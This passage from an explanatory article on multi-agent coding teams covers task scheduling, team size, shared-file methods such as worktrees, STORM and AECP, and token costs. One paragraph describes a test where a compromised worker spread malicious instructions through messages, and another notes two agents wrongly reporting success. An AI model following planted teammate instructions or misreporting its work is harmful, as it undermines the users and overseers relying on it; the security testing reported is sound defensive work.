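| Commit0-Lite, GLM 4.7 | 42.9 | 46.5 | 3.6 | 0.095 |
| Commit0-Lite, MiniMax 2.5 | 42.3 | 57.0 | 14.7 | 0.007 |
| PaperBench, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 57.2 | 63.3 | 6.1 | 0.046 |
| PaperBench, GLM 4.7 | 38.0 | 45.4 | 7.4 | 0.034 |
| PaperBench, MiniMax 2.5 | 10.5 | 36.1 | 25.6 | below 0.0001 |

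The p-value is the probability of a gain at least this large if CAID made no real difference. Geng and Neubig used one-sided tests, which test only for an improvement. Two-sided tests would roughly double the p-values, and those for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GLM 4.7 on PaperBench would then exceed the usual significance threshold of 0.05.

The paper's abstract reports gains of 14.7 and 25.6 points, both for MiniMax 2.5, which had the lowest single-agent score on each benchmark. Claude Sonnet 4.5's gains of about 6 points are the better guide for anyone using a strong model.

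The results for individual papers help explain the 25.6-point gain. Working alone, MiniMax 2.5 scored zero on 13 of the 20 papers. Five of those runs lasted almost exactly an hour, which suggests that a time limit cut them off, while several CAID runs lasted longer. Much of the gain therefore comes from CAID producing something gradable where the single agent had produced nothing. On Commit0-Lite, three libraries (simpy, parsel and minitorch) account for about two thirds of the same model's gain.

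Claude Sonnet 4.5's gains were more widespread but still uneven. With CAID, it scored higher on 10 libraries, lower on three and the same on three. On PaperBench, it did better on 13 papers and worse on seven. The Commit0 figures may also slightly overstate how well CAID would do on ordinary work, given the access to the deciding tests that Lyu and colleagues point out.

### The file that nobody was assigned

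A single assignment can also matter more than averages show. Geng and Neubig compared two CAID runs and a single-agent run on minitorch, a small machine-learning library. Many of its tests depend on autodiff.py, the file that computes derivatives.

| Run on minitorch | Work on autodiff.py | Tests passed |
|---|---|---|
| CAID, run 1 | Never assigned | 8.7% |
| Single agent | Started but incomplete | 17.4% |
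| CAID, run 2 | Assigned to one worker, with sustained effort | 34.3% |

In the first run, several workers were busy with files other than autodiff.py, yet the team passed half as many tests as an agent working alone. In the second, progress on autodiff.py came before progress on the files that depend on it. Two runs can't prove that this file caused the whole difference, but it is a plausible explanation because code that needs derivatives can't pass its tests without them.

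The gap also shows how noisy the main results are. The full results list minitorch at 34.4% for CAID with Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the published average seems to include a run like the second. If that score were 8.7%, the average gain on Commit0-Lite would fall from 6.0 to about 4.4 points.

The readiness rule doesn't prevent this failure, because it determines only which parts may start. The orchestrator still has to choose among them, and Geng and Neubig say that CAID's choices rest mainly on prompts. Li and colleagues found the same failure in Kimi Code. When its orchestrator was rebuilding a library called verifiers, it assigned five workers to the parsers, utilities, documentation, examples and a mock client, but assigned nobody to the core module. Such cases were rare, making up 16 of the 804 coordination failures they identified, while 154 involved starting too many workers for the available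 time.

A script can easily catch unassigned parts before any worker starts by comparing the list of parts with the list of assignments. It can also count how many other parts depend on each part, directly or indirectly. In the expense tracker, the count is three for models.py, one each for storage.py and report.py, and zero for cli.py. The script should stop the run if an unassigned part has a high count.

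### How many workers

On Commit0-Lite, CAID's average score rose when Geng and Neubig increased the number of workers from two to four, then fell at eight. On PaperBench, using more than two workers added almost nothing to the score. They offer two explanations. A job has only so many parts that can proceed independently, and splitting it more finely creates extra work at merging. The orchestrator can also keep track of only so much information about dependencies, progress and assignments, so it makes more mistakes as the team grows.

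Geng and Neubig give the example of simpy, a simulation library. With four workers, each had its own files, and the team passed 92.1% of the tests. With eight, the orchestrator gave several workers different functions in the same file, events.py, and the team passed 44.3%. They attribute the drop more to how the orchestrator divided the work than to the number of workers.

The prompt may also contribute to the problem. It makes the orchestrator responsible for maximising the use of its workers and allows it to split a file that has many unfinished functions. If an orchestrator has eight workers and too few separate files, it can keep them all busy only by assigning several to the same file.

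Before the job starts, the graph gives an upper limit on how many workers can be useful at once. Mieczkowski and colleagues activate min(|Fₜ|, |W|) workers in each round, where |Fₜ| is the number of parts on the frontier and |W| is the number of workers available. The expense tracker never has more than two parts ready, so a third worker would never have anything to do. The number of ready parts is a better guide to how many workers to create than the difficulty of the task. In the runs that Li and colleagues studied, orchestrators created 6.7 workers on average for easy tasks and 15.8 for hard ones, but a task can be hard because of one difficult component that only one worker can sensibly write.

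Even below that limit, dividing the work more finely can be a mistake. Yang, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *When Parallelism Pays Off*, express the trade-off as a formula for a division P of the files among workers:

T(P) = W(P) + α × C(P)

W(P) is the time taken by the longest chain of work that must happen in sequence, including the time files wait for a busy worker. C(P) is the total strength of the dependencies between files with different owners. The constant α converts C(P) into units of time, and the best division has the lowest T(P).

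Suppose models.py and cli.py each take two minutes, storage.py and report.py each take three, and every dependency between workers adds one minute.

| Division of the expense tracker | W | C | T, with α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One worker for everything | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| One worker per file | 7 | 4 | 11 |
| One worker for report.py, another for the rest | 7 | 2 | 9 |

Using one worker per file is the worst of the three. Workers can never work on more than two files at once, so the longest chain is the same as with two workers, but there are twice as many dependencies between workers.

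Yang and colleagues built Co-Coder on this idea. It gives closely linked files to the same worker and starts each file as soon as the files it needs are complete. Files that much of the project depends on get their own worker so they don't wait behind other work. All four setups below ran on gpt-5-mini.

| Average tests passed | Single agent | One worker per file | Claude Code agent team | Co-Coder |
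|---|---|---|---|---|
| DevEval, 10 small projects | 56.8% | 57.7% | 54.1% | 68.1% |
| CodeProjectEval, 18 larger projects | 20.1% | 23.3% | 16.3% | 34.1% |

Using one worker per file was barely better than using a single agent, while Co-Coder gained 11 to 14 points. Co-Coder differs from the one-per-file setup in both grouping and scheduling, so the table doesn't show which difference helped. The Claude Code result deserves little weight because Claude Code had to run on another company's small model.

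On CodeProjectEval, Co-Coder gained more on projects with more dependencies per file. This seems to conflict with *When to Use Subagents* (Yuan, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which found that workers tend to help when the pieces have few links between them and that a single agent often handles tightly connected work better. Both results can hold if the links that matter are those inside a group of files, because Co-Coder keeps most of those links with one worker. If almost every file depends on almost every other, Co-Coder forms a single group and works like a single agent. Yuan and colleagues also found that adding agents did not reliably help.

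I would use one worker for each cleanly separate group of files, up to the largest number of parts ever ready at once. If neither number is known, *ParallelPilot*'s default of three workers is a reasonable start.

### Why warnings arrive too late

A team could also skip the scheduling, let every worker start, and warn a worker when a teammate touches something it needs. *Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents* (Muku, 2026) compared the two approaches with a benchmark called NP-Bench. Its nine scripted scenarios include agents that rewrite the same file and an agent that changes an interface other agents use. Each scripted agent makes a naive edit unless a warning reaches it in time or the planner has given it a different assignment. A real git merge and a check of the merged code then determine whether the scenario succeeded.

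| Result over nine scenarios | No coordination | Warnings | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenarios that merged cleanly and worked | 1 | 4 | 9 |
| Merge conflicts | 13 | 12 | 0 |
| Lines of code to redo | 54 | 49 | 0 |

The one success without coordination was the control scenario, in which the tasks had nothing to do with each other.

Warnings can come too late to prevent a conflict. Suppose worker A's edit becomes visible at time a, the system takes time d to notice it and warn worker B, and B writes its own edit at time b. The warning helps only if a + d < b. When B starts after A has finished, there is plenty of time, and in the scenarios of this kind warnings did as well as the planner. When both start together and work at similar speeds, a and b are nearly equal, so even a short delay means B learns about the conflict after creating it. When Muku had between 2 and 32 scripted agents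 rewrite one file at once, warnings prevented none of the conflicts.

The planner avoids this by scheduling tasks before anyone edits. Each task comes with a list of the files it will write and the interfaces it uses. The planner puts tasks that would write the same file into different batches, and it schedules a task that changes an interface to merge before the tasks that use that interface.

CAID delays the start of dependent work, while Muku's algorithm orders the merges and considers only overlapping files when forming batches. The algorithm would put all four parts of the expense tracker into one batch, tell the workers about the new currency field in advance, and merge models.py first. This reduces waiting, but the orchestrator has to specify the interface correctly before anyone has written it, whereas CAID's workers can read the merged code.

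The nine successes are weak evidence of how real models would behave. The script makes every agent follow its assignment, so agents assigned to separate files can't produce conflicts in the same file. Muku also wrote the lists of files and interfaces by hand, but a real orchestrator would have to work them out from the request and could get them wrong. And nine constructed scenarios can't show how often such collisions happen in ordinary projects.

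Muku therefore ran a smaller test with real models. One agent changed an invoice field from dollars to whole cents and renamed it, while another wrote code that used the field. The merged program failed in every run without coordination and in every run with warnings. With the planner, it worked in all 15 runs with Claude Opus 4.8, all five with GPT-5-Codex and three of five with the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. In a separate test with Opus 4.8, none of five agents edited a file they had been told to leave alone. With only five runs, however, the true rate of such edits could be as high as about 43%, by the 95% interval Muku uses elsewhere.

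However, the live test doesn't isolate the effect of timing. The warning was only that a teammate might be editing something, while the planner's instructions described the new field exactly. Part of the planner's advantage may come from this extra detail, and Muku has not yet tested a late warning with the same details.

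## Letting workers share files safely

A good plan keeps most workers out of each other's files, but workers still read files they don't own, and sometimes two need to change the same one. A team therefore needs a way to stop one worker's changes from erasing or breaking another's.

### How two correct changes can break a program

The simplest failure is a lost update. Suppose two workers in a shared directory both open report.py. One fixes a rounding error, the other adds a heading, and each saves the whole file. The later save erases the earlier change, and neither worker sees an error. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *Position* that agents are especially prone to such accidents because a model may reason for seconds or even minutes after reading a file. Saving a file takes milliseconds, so other agents have plenty of time to change something the model relies on.

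Git prevents lost updates if workers commit from separate copies. When two changes touch the same lines, git reports a textual conflict and stops the merge until someone resolves it. When they touch different parts, git combines them without checking whether the result works, because it only compares text. *AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub* (2026) distinguishes build conflicts, where the merged code doesn't compile or fails automatic analysis, from semantic conflicts, where the code runs but the changes contradict each other. In its broader sense, "semantic conflict" covers both kinds, since git detects neither.

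*Passes Alone, Fails Together* (Xia, Wu and Park, 2026) gives the example of a program that looks up prices in a database. Worker A adds a cache, which keeps a copy of each price after the first lookup, and changes the existing update function to delete a price from the cache when that price changes. Worker B starts from the old code and adds a function that updates many prices at once, directly in the database. Both changes work alone, and git merges them without a conflict. But if someone looks up a price of 100 and a bulk update then lowers it to 80, the next lookup still returns 100. Worker B never saw worker A's new rule that every price change must also delete the old price from the cache.

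Worker B's error is a stale read, because it relied on code that another worker had since changed. Workers can also guess wrong about each other's code. In one of the team runs on solar that Lyu and colleagues examined, a worker called another worker's module with an argument the module didn't accept. This made 34 tests fail until a third worker fixed the module.

Nobody knows how common semantic conflicts are in everyday agent work. Xia and colleagues count a test as evidence of one only if it passes with each change alone and fails with both:

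Δ = |F(A and B together) \ (F(A) ∪ F(B))|

Here F is the set of failing tests, and the backslash removes those that already failed with A or B alone. Agents redid 417 pairs of real changes to Django, a Python web framework, in 834 runs, and only one run had such a failure. In another test, a script changed the interface of a Django function while an agent wrote code that used it, and 105 of 108 runs failed. Neither figure estimates the rate in ordinary work, because Django's developers had already reviewed the real changes and probably made them compatible, while the scripted changes were designed to clash.

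Their first grading method had also made conflicts look much more common. It ran both tasks' tests on the merged code but only one task's tests on each separate change. It therefore counted a conflict even when one change by itself broke the other task's tests. Anyone measuring conflicts in their own project should run the same tests on all three versions.

A short description of the other worker's finished change rescued 89 of the 108 runs. Such descriptions averaged about 130 tokens in an earlier test. A script generated them, so they were complete and correct, whereas messages that agents write during the work may help less. Still, many of these failures come from missing information. The main ways of sharing files differ in when a worker gets that information and whether anything forces the worker to use it.

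### Instructions and worktrees

The least strict method is to put all workers in one directory and tell them to stay out of each other's files. Geng and Neubig call this soft isolation. It needs no extra software, and every worker sees the others' latest code. But workers also see each other's unfinished edits, which can make their tests fail.

Without assignments, collisions are likely even in small teams. Cho and Lee (2026), in *AgentRoom*, calculate the chance that at least two of N agents pick the same file when each chooses independently from K files:

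p = 1 − (1 − 1/K) × (1 − 2/K) × … × (1 − (N − 1)/K)

For two agents and five files, p is 20%. For four agents and ten files, it is about 50%.

Assigning separate files prevents these collisions if the workers comply, but it doesn't prevent stale reads. *CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this with two agents on a live server cluster. One agent repaired services that were running a faulty software version, while the other created a trial copy of one of them. The agents never changed the same object, but the second had read the version number before the repair. Its copy therefore ran the faulty version, though both agents reported success.

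Worktrees are stricter because they keep each worker's unfinished changes away from the other workers. *Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering* (2026) explains that this moves conflicts from working time, when they go unnoticed, to merge time, when git can report them. However, git reports only textual conflicts, so semantic ones still go unnoticed until a test or a reviewer finds them. Each worker's copy also becomes more out of date as the others make progress.

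Even when the harness enforces this separation, as Claude Code's does, worktrees still share some things. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), they use the same git data, and a command that a user permanently approves in one worktree is usually approved in all of them. A team also can't use a worktree to copy a live system, such as a production database, because worktrees copy only files.

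The way the copies are combined also matters. In one of Cho and Lee's tests, two Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents built a financial ledger in separate directories, and a script then combined their files, keeping only the later version when both had written a file with the same name. The results averaged 0.456 on a quality scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.544 for a single agent. Two agents that shared a directory, and had tools for claiming files and sending messages, scored 0.669. This is weak evidence about git worktrees, because the script loses updates by design, but it is a good reason not to replace git with a simple copying script.

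### How STORM checks each write

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent Collaboration with State Management*, propose putting all workers in one directory and having software check every write. Their system, STORM (STate-ORiented Management), has an orchestrator that gives each worker a separate set of files. Workers may still read other files, and sometimes have to edit them. STORM handles this as follows:

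1. Every file has a version number, which starts at 1 and goes up by 1 with each accepted write.
2. When a worker reads a file, STORM returns the content with its version number and records both the file and the number for that worker.
3. When the worker tries to write, STORM compares every version in its record with the current one.
4. If they all match, STORM accepts the write. If any differs, STORM rejects it.
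5. A rejected worker receives the current content of the file it wanted to write and a list of the other files that have changed since it read them. If the target file itself has changed, it also receives the differences.
6. STORM briefly reserves the target file for the rejected worker. Otherwise two workers could keep invalidating each other's attempts.

Let Sᵢ be the record of what worker i has read, as pairs of a file g and the version v_read(g) that the worker saw. Let v_now(g) be the file's current version. The rule is:

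Worker i may write ⇔ v_read(g) = v_now(g) for every file g in Sᵢ

Suppose worker A is changing report.py in the expense tracker, and worker B decides to rename the "currency" field in models.py to "currency_code".

| Event | Current version of models.py | Current version of report.py | Versions A has read |
|---|---|---|---|
| A reads both files | 3 | 1 | models.py 3, report.py 1 |
| B renames the field | 4 | 1 | models.py 3, report.py 1 |
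| A tries to write report.py, and STORM rejects it | 4 | 1 | models.py 3, report.py 1 |
| A reads models.py again and uses the new name | 4 | 1 | models.py 4, report.py 1 |
| A writes report.py, and STORM accepts it | 4 | 2 | models.py 4, report.py 2 |

Nobody else had changed report.py, so a check of that file alone would have accepted the first attempt. Git would also have merged the two changes, because they are in different files. The program would then have failed when report.py tried to read a field that no longer existed.

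However, if A writes report.py first and B renames the field a minute later without ever having read report.py, STORM accepts both writes and the program breaks in the same way. The rule ensures that a worker's information is current when it writes, but it doesn't protect finished code from later changes elsewhere, so a team using STORM still needs to run all the tests together.

Version numbers also don't show what a change is for. STORM's prompt instructs workers to put a short comment above each block they change, with their name and intention. Worker B's comment might be "# worker_b: store the currency as a three-letter code in capitals". Any worker that later opens models.py sees the rule, which could prevent the earlier mix-up between "eur" and "EUR".

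Liu and colleagues acknowledge several limitations of STORM. It checks writes made with its file editor, but workers can also change files with shell commands, and it detects those changes only afterwards. It also rejects some harmless writes, such as when two workers edit unrelated functions in the same file, so files that every worker uses can become bottlenecks.

Databases have long used two similar methods, but agents make both of them less efficient. With locking, an agent reserves everything it reads or writes until its task is done. The other method lets agents work freely, checks for conflicts at the end and restarts any task that relied on outdated information. In ten workloads with many conflicts, the CoAgent study found that locking was only 1.04 times as fast as running the agents one after another. Checking at the end was slower than running them one after another and used 1.83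 times the tokens. STORM should waste less work because it rejects a single write instead of a whole task, but the CoAgent study didn't test it.

### Two studies that disagree

Geng and Neubig compared instructions with worktrees using Claude Sonnet 4.5. Liu and colleagues repeated the comparison with Sonnet 4.6 and added STORM. Commit0-Lite scores are averages over its 16 libraries.

| Study, benchmark and model | Single agent | Instructions | Worktrees | STORM |
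|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geng and Neubig, Commit0-Lite, Sonnet 4.5 | 53.1 | 56.1 | 59.1 | – |
| Liu and colleagues, Commit0-Lite, Sonnet 4.6 | 66.4 | 65.4 | 63.8 | 82.5 |
| Liu and colleagues, Commit0-Lite, Qwen 3.6 Plus | 75.3 | – | 57.4 | 70.5 |
| Liu and colleagues, Commit0-Lite, DeepSeek V4 Pro | 65.2 | – | 44.0 | 63.2 |
| Geng and Neubig, PaperBench, Sonnet 4.5 | 57.2 | 55.5 | 63.3 | – |
| Liu and colleagues, PaperBench, Sonnet 4.6 | 68.7 | – | 72.7 | 74.1 |

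Worktrees beat the single agent on Commit0-Lite by 6 points in the first study but trailed it by 2.6 points in the second. The second study's single agent was stronger, which may explain the change, but STORM scored 82.5, so a team could still improve on it a lot.

The worktree team's low average with Sonnet 4.6 seems to come from two libraries. It scored 0.3% on chardet and 5.8% on pyjwt, while the single agent scored almost 100% on both. Geng and Neubig's worktree team had reached 62.2% on pyjwt with the older model, so something probably went badly wrong in the later run. Over the other 14 libraries, the single agent averages 61.7, worktrees 72.5 and STORM 85.6. Leaving out a team's two worst results favors it, but the comparison shows that worktrees rank below the single agent only because of those two runs. STORM leads both whether or not they are included.

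The two worktree teams may also have merged their work differently. CAID merges each commit as it arrives, whereas Liu and colleagues describe their version as merging after the workers finish, with a second round for repairs. If the workers in Liu and colleagues' team waited longer for each other's changes, more incompatible code would have built up before each merge.

STORM's comments about intentions may matter more than the rejections from its version checks. When Liu and colleagues removed the comments, STORM's score fell from 82.5 to 70.9, cutting its lead over worktrees from 18.7 points to 7.1. The share of all tests passed, a measure that large libraries dominate, fell from 46.2% to 26.6%, barely above the worktree team's 24.6%. The comments are also easy to copy, although workers in separate worktrees would see them only after a merge. STORM's team cost about $292, compared with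 $212 for worktrees and $66 for the single agent.

Liu and colleagues argue that STORM helps most where the parts of a program depend heavily on each other. On such libraries, STORM scored 70.9% and worktrees scored 36.3%. But the comparison is somewhat circular, because they sorted the libraries partly by how often the orchestrator had rejected work. A library could therefore count as difficult because a team had done badly on it.

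With Qwen and DeepSeek, the single agent had a higher average than STORM, but its lead depends on one library for each model. With Qwen, the single agent scored 98.8% on jinja and STORM scored zero. The results list identical costs and times for the STORM and worktree runs on jinja, so Liu and colleagues may have entered one run twice. Without jinja, STORM would lead by 75.2 to 73.7. With DeepSeek, the single agent scored 99.7% on chardet and STORM scored 1.3%. Without chardet, STORM would lead by 67.4 to 63.0. These gaps are too small to give either setup a clear advantage with these models.

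With both models, STORM passed a larger share of all tests than the single agent. With Qwen, STORM passed 61.4% and the single agent passed 34.0%. The gap was largely due to babel, a library with thousands of tests, where STORM passed 74.2% and the single agent passed 3.6%. The per-library score is more useful to someone with many small projects, while the share of all tests is more informative for someone with one large project.

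On PaperBench, Geng and Neubig's agent team with instructions scored below the single agent, which seems to count against shared directories. They think that workers in one directory interfere with each other when they aren't given a file structure. But STORM also uses one directory and scored higher than worktrees in the later study, so sharing may work if software checks the writes. This evidence is weak, because the difference is only 1.4 points over 20 papers and a language model graded the code.

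Worktrees remain a sensible default for a team built with ordinary tools, because they prevent silent overwriting and need only git. Merging often and updating each worker's copy before its next assignment should reduce stale reads. A shared directory without checks is harder to justify when several workers write code.

### More workers with STORM

CAID's average score on Commit0-Lite fell when Geng and Neubig went from four workers to eight. STORM's rose:

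| Maximum workers | Average used | Average score per library | Share of all tests passed | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.0 | 71.3 | 38.2% | $199 |
| 4 | 3.6 | 83.3 | 46.4% | $292 |
| 8 | 6.4 | 87.1 | 69.7% | $429 |

The scores for four workers are calculated from the gains that Liu and colleagues report for this test. They differ slightly from the main results of 82.5 and 46.2%.

These figures are good evidence that a larger team doesn't have to do worse. CAID failed on simpy because it gave several workers functions in the same file, an overlap that STORM is designed to handle. STORM's orchestrator also consistently gave simple libraries only two workers, however many it was allowed.

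But most of the gain from raising the limit from four workers to eight came from two libraries. Babel rose from 20.2% to 57.5% and jinja from 47.7% to 66.5%. Together they account for about 3.5 points of the 3.8-point average gain, so the other 14 libraries hardly changed on average. Each extra point cost about $8 when the limit went from two to four workers, and about $36 when it went from four to eight.

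A larger team could also take more steps in total, because each worker had up to 80 steps per task. On a library as big as babel, the extra steps may have helped as much as the parallel work. Liu and colleagues didn't test four workers with twice as many steps, which would have distinguished between the two explanations.

Raising the limit from four to eight also seemed to increase crowding. The share of first-round tasks that overlapped with another task's files rose from 21.7% to 35.1%, and the share of reviewed changes that the orchestrator accepted fell from 81.2% to 67.1%. Checking writes seems to make this crowding tolerable without removing it.

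### Interface agreements that software can check

STORM notifies a worker that a file has changed, but it doesn't record what the workers have agreed on. A written plan or interface description can do that, but it may not be enough on its own because workers can overlook it or depart from it. Xue, Wang and colleagues (2026) therefore have the harness deliver and check such documents in their Artifact-Exclusive Communication Protocol (*AECP*). Workers share one directory and can exchange information only through two types of structured record, which the harness processes, and not through free-form messages.

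Xue and colleagues chose these types after studying a team of agents that used ordinary messages on the 104 tasks of NL2Repo. Another model labelled every step of the runs. By its count, the agents used 26.8% of the tokens to rediscover things another agent had already found, and 22.2% to rework code because they had made incompatible decisions.

A Knowledge Artifact is meant to reduce the repeated exploration. It contains a finding, the files or functions it applies to and, if possible, a small test. In the expense tracker, one worker might record that load_expenses returns an empty list when no saved file exists. The harness runs the test and doesn't publish the finding if the test fails. When another worker later opens storage.py, the harness adds the finding to what that worker reads, so the worker doesn't have to remember an old message or know to search for one.

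A Contract Artifact describes how other code may use a module. For report.py, a simplified version could look like this:

```json
{
  "owner": "worker_2",
  "symbols": [{
    "name": "report.monthly_totals",
    "kind": "function",
    "params": {"expenses": "list", "month": "str"},
    "usage": {"returns_type": "dict"}
  }]
}
```

The harness uses this description in three ways:

- **Before the code exists,** it creates a stub of monthly_totals in report.py. The worker on cli.py can import the function and write code around it at once, while CAID would make that worker wait for the finished version.
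- **When the owner submits the module,** a checker compares the code with the contract without running it. If the function lacks the "month" input, for example, the harness rejects the submission. If the checker can't decide something from the text of the code, it leaves that point to the tests.
- **When the owner changes the contract,** the harness notifies every worker that has registered as a user of the changed function. Those workers can't finish until they have read the new contract and registered again.

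The last rule covers a case that STORM misses, where a contract changes after another worker has written code that depends on it. The rule doesn't guarantee that the worker will fix its code, because the harness only checks that the worker has read the new contract.

The checker also looks only at the form of an interface. If report.py groups totals under "eur" and cli.py looks for "EUR", both can satisfy the contract despite the mismatch. In an example from *The Specification Gap* (2026), two agents wrote parts of the same class, and one stored students in a list while the other used a dictionary. An agent that merged their code with the full written specification passed 30 of 31 tests. With only the function signatures and a correct report of the conflicts, it passed two. The report identified where the two versions disagreed but not which one was right. A useful contract should therefore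 describe behaviour in words, even if software can check only part of it.

Xue and colleagues tested AECP with five models on three benchmarks, Doc2Repo, NL2Repo and CodeProjectEval, with 172 tasks in total. They ran each setup three times. Every team had three workers, and all teams used the same plan and assignments for a given task. The single agent also planned before it started.

| Setup | Average share of hidden tests passed |
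|---|---|
| Single agent | 47.1% |
| Team with free-form messages, one directory | about 41% |
| Team with separate worktrees, modelled on CAID | about 48% |
| Team with AECP, one directory | 52.1% |

The paper reports relative improvements of 10.6%, 28.2% and 8.5% over the single agent, the message team and the worktree team, or about 5, 11 and 4 percentage points. AECP had the highest score, or tied for it, in 14 of the 15 combinations of model and benchmark. It used 46% more tokens on average than the single agent, but fewer than the worktree team in all but one combination.

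The comparison with the message team is the most informative because both teams shared a directory and differed only in how they coordinated. Sharing a directory worked worse than using worktrees when workers relied on messages, but better when the harness enforced agreements. This fits the STORM results and makes it more plausible that the checks matter more than whether workers share a directory.

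In the NL2Repo runs with Claude Opus 4.6, the harness's checks rejected 16% of submissions, and at least one submission broke its contract in 54% of tasks. Another model judged that workers used only 36% of the findings they received. Adding the two types of record one at a time reduced the worktree team's token use from 12.3 million to 9.2 million and then to 8.0 million. But the first step also moved the workers into one directory, and the paper doesn't report scores for the steps, so it is unclear which part of AECP improves the code.

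The benefit over one agent was small with the strongest model. On NL2Repo, Opus 4.8 scored 0.65 alone and 0.68 with AECP, a difference about as large as the variation between runs (0.03 to 0.04). When Xue and colleagues let the orchestrator choose the team size, it used a single worker for 39 of the 104 tasks and more than three for only three tasks. The average score was the same as when it always used three workers.

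Removing messages also closed one route for spreading harmful instructions. Xue and colleagues set up 20 cases in which a compromised worker tried to get its teammates to make malicious changes. With free-form messages, the instructions reached another worker in 19 cases, and a worker followed them in eight. With AECP, both numbers were zero because the compromised worker tried to send a message but couldn't. An attacker that knew the system could instead put the instructions in a Knowledge Artifact or the shared code, but the test didn't cover this.

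## Measuring coordination cost in turns and tokens

Safer file sharing can be expensive. On Commit0-Lite, STORM's team of agents cost more than four times as much as the single agent. A builder can't tell from that total what to change, because it combines the cost of writing code with the cost of coordinating the agents.

A turn is one request to a model and its response. Turns are easy to count, but one may involve a thousand tokens and the next a hundred thousand. Tokens also differ in price. For GPT-5.6 Sol, Lyu and colleagues used list prices of $4 per million tokens for new input, $0.40 for cached input and $20 for output, which includes the model's reasoning. Cached input is text that the provider has already processed for a recent request, such as the earlier part of the same conversation.

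### Where the extra tokens go

A team spends tokens on five things that a single agent mostly avoids or has less of:

| Extra tokens | In the expense tracker | What increases them |
|---|---|---|
| Briefs | The orchestrator writes four, and each worker reads one | More assignments, longer instructions |
| Repeated reading | Agents open files 12 times in total, instead of 4 | More workers that need the same files |
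| Reports | Each worker writes one, and the orchestrator reads it | More assignments, longer reports |
| Retries after conflicts | A worker fetches the latest code, repairs its change and tests again | Overlapping assignments, late merges |
| The orchestrator's history | Every request includes the plan and all earlier reports | More reports, more requests per report |

The count of 12 assumes that the orchestrator opens all four files and that each worker opens its own file and that file's direct dependencies. The worker on models.py therefore opens one file, the workers on storage.py and report.py open two each, and the worker on cli.py opens three.

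A longer brief can save money by reducing repeated reading. Geng and Neubig tell CAID's orchestrator to summarise the relevant structure and dependencies in each brief, so that workers don't have to explore the repository again. At Sol's prices, writing 300 extra tokens costs 0.6 cents, while opening 5,000 tokens of source files costs 2 cents, plus 0.2 cents for every later turn that includes them.

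Workers usually account for most of a team's cost, but the orchestrator also costs more than a single agent. In Lyu and colleagues' runs on NL2Repo, workers made up 67% of the team's cost. The orchestrator alone cost 1.3 times as much as a single agent, so the team would have cost more even if the workers had been free. When the workers ran on the much cheaper Luna model, their share fell to 3%, but the orchestrator's cost rose to 1.6 times a single agent's. The orchestrator may have had to do or correct more of the work itself.

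*Phase-Scheduled Multi-Agent Systems for Token-Efficient Coordination* (2026) reports that code-review systems with five agents used 42,000 to 71,000 tokens per run, and that 29 to 38% of these were context for agents that didn't act on it. In *Brain-Inspired Graph Multi-Agent Systems for LLM Reasoning* (2026), the orchestrator used 16.9 to 25.2% of the tokens to choose which agent to run next. The tasks in that paper were puzzles, so the share could be quite different for code.

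In *Tokenomics*, Salim, Latendresse and colleagues (2026) logged every model call while ChatDev wrote 30 small programs with GPT-5. Code review used 59.4% of the tokens on average, and the initial coding used only 8.6%. Input made up 53.9% of all tokens, which they interpret as a "communication tax" from agents passing the same code back and forth.

The study shows that a builder who measures only the writing of code will miss most of the tokens, but not that most of the money went on communication. At Sol's prices, input would make up only about 19% of the bill for that mix of tokens, even without caching, because output costs five times as much. The study also had no single agent for comparison, and some of the review presumably improved the programs.

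### The orchestrator's growing history

Suppose m workers' reports reach the orchestrator one at a time, each s tokens long, and the orchestrator makes one request after each. Every request includes all the reports so far. The orchestrator therefore reads s tokens after the first report, 2s after the second and ms after the last:

s + 2s + … + ms = s × m(m + 1)/2

If an orchestrator receives 12 reports of 800 tokens, one per turn, and rereads all the earlier reports each time, it reads 62,400 tokens in total, although the reports contain only 9,600. With 48 reports it reads 940,800 tokens, about 15 times as many for four times the reports.

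A real orchestrator usually does more than this. If it makes five requests per report, to inspect the change, merge it and run tests, it reads 312,000 tokens over the twelve reports. That total excludes its standing instructions, its own messages and the output of its commands.

With caching, the provider charges the full input price for each report once and a tenth of that for each later reading, as long as the text is still in its cache. That gives s × m tokens at the full price and s × m(m − 1)/2 at the cached price. Summarising reduces the amount of text. In the last column below, the orchestrator replaces its whole history with a 1,000-token summary after every 12 reports, and the figures include the three requests for these summaries.

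| | 12 reports | 48 reports | 48 reports with summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input tokens | 62,400 | 940,800 | 316,400 |
| Cost without caching | $0.25 | $3.76 | $1.33 |
| Cost with caching | $0.06 | $0.51 | $0.34 |

With caching, summaries still cut the reading by two thirds but the bill by only about a third. Rereading still grows quadratically, and beyond 21 reports it costs more than reading each report for the first time. Cached text also takes up as much of the context window as new text. Very long requests can cost more per token. Sol's list prices rise for requests above 272,000 input tokens, though none of the runs that Lyu and colleagues priced had a request that long.

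Each report already summarizes a worker's conversation, so summarizing the reports drops details a second time, and later work may need them. CAID periodically condenses its orchestrator's history but keeps the dependency graph, the finished tasks and the unresolved errors. The expense tracker's rule that currency codes are uppercase doesn't fall into any of these categories. If the summary omits it, a brief written afterwards may omit it too, and the "eur" and "EUR" problem returns. A file of settled decisions, which the orchestrator reads before writing each brief, would use a few hundred tokens and prevent this.

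A summary can also give one detail too much weight, as the notes of the resumed session on delta did with syntax highlighting.

### Turns in the Google and MIT study

The study by Kim and colleagues is the most systematic attempt so far to measure coordination. It compares configurations. A configuration is one model in one of the five arrangements on one benchmark. The first version, which appeared in December 2025, covered 180 configurations on four benchmarks, according to their January 2026 summary for Google. None of those benchmarks involved repairing software. The enlarged version covers 260 configurations on six benchmarks. It adds SWE-bench Verified, where agents fix real issues from GitHub projects, and Terminal-Bench, where they carry out tasks on a command line.

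All arrangements had the same tools and task prompts. The centralised one had an orchestrator and three workers, with at most five rounds and three steps per worker in each round. Kim and colleagues define overhead and efficiency as follows:

Overhead = (T_team − T_single) / T_single × 100%

Efficiency = S / (T_team / T_single)

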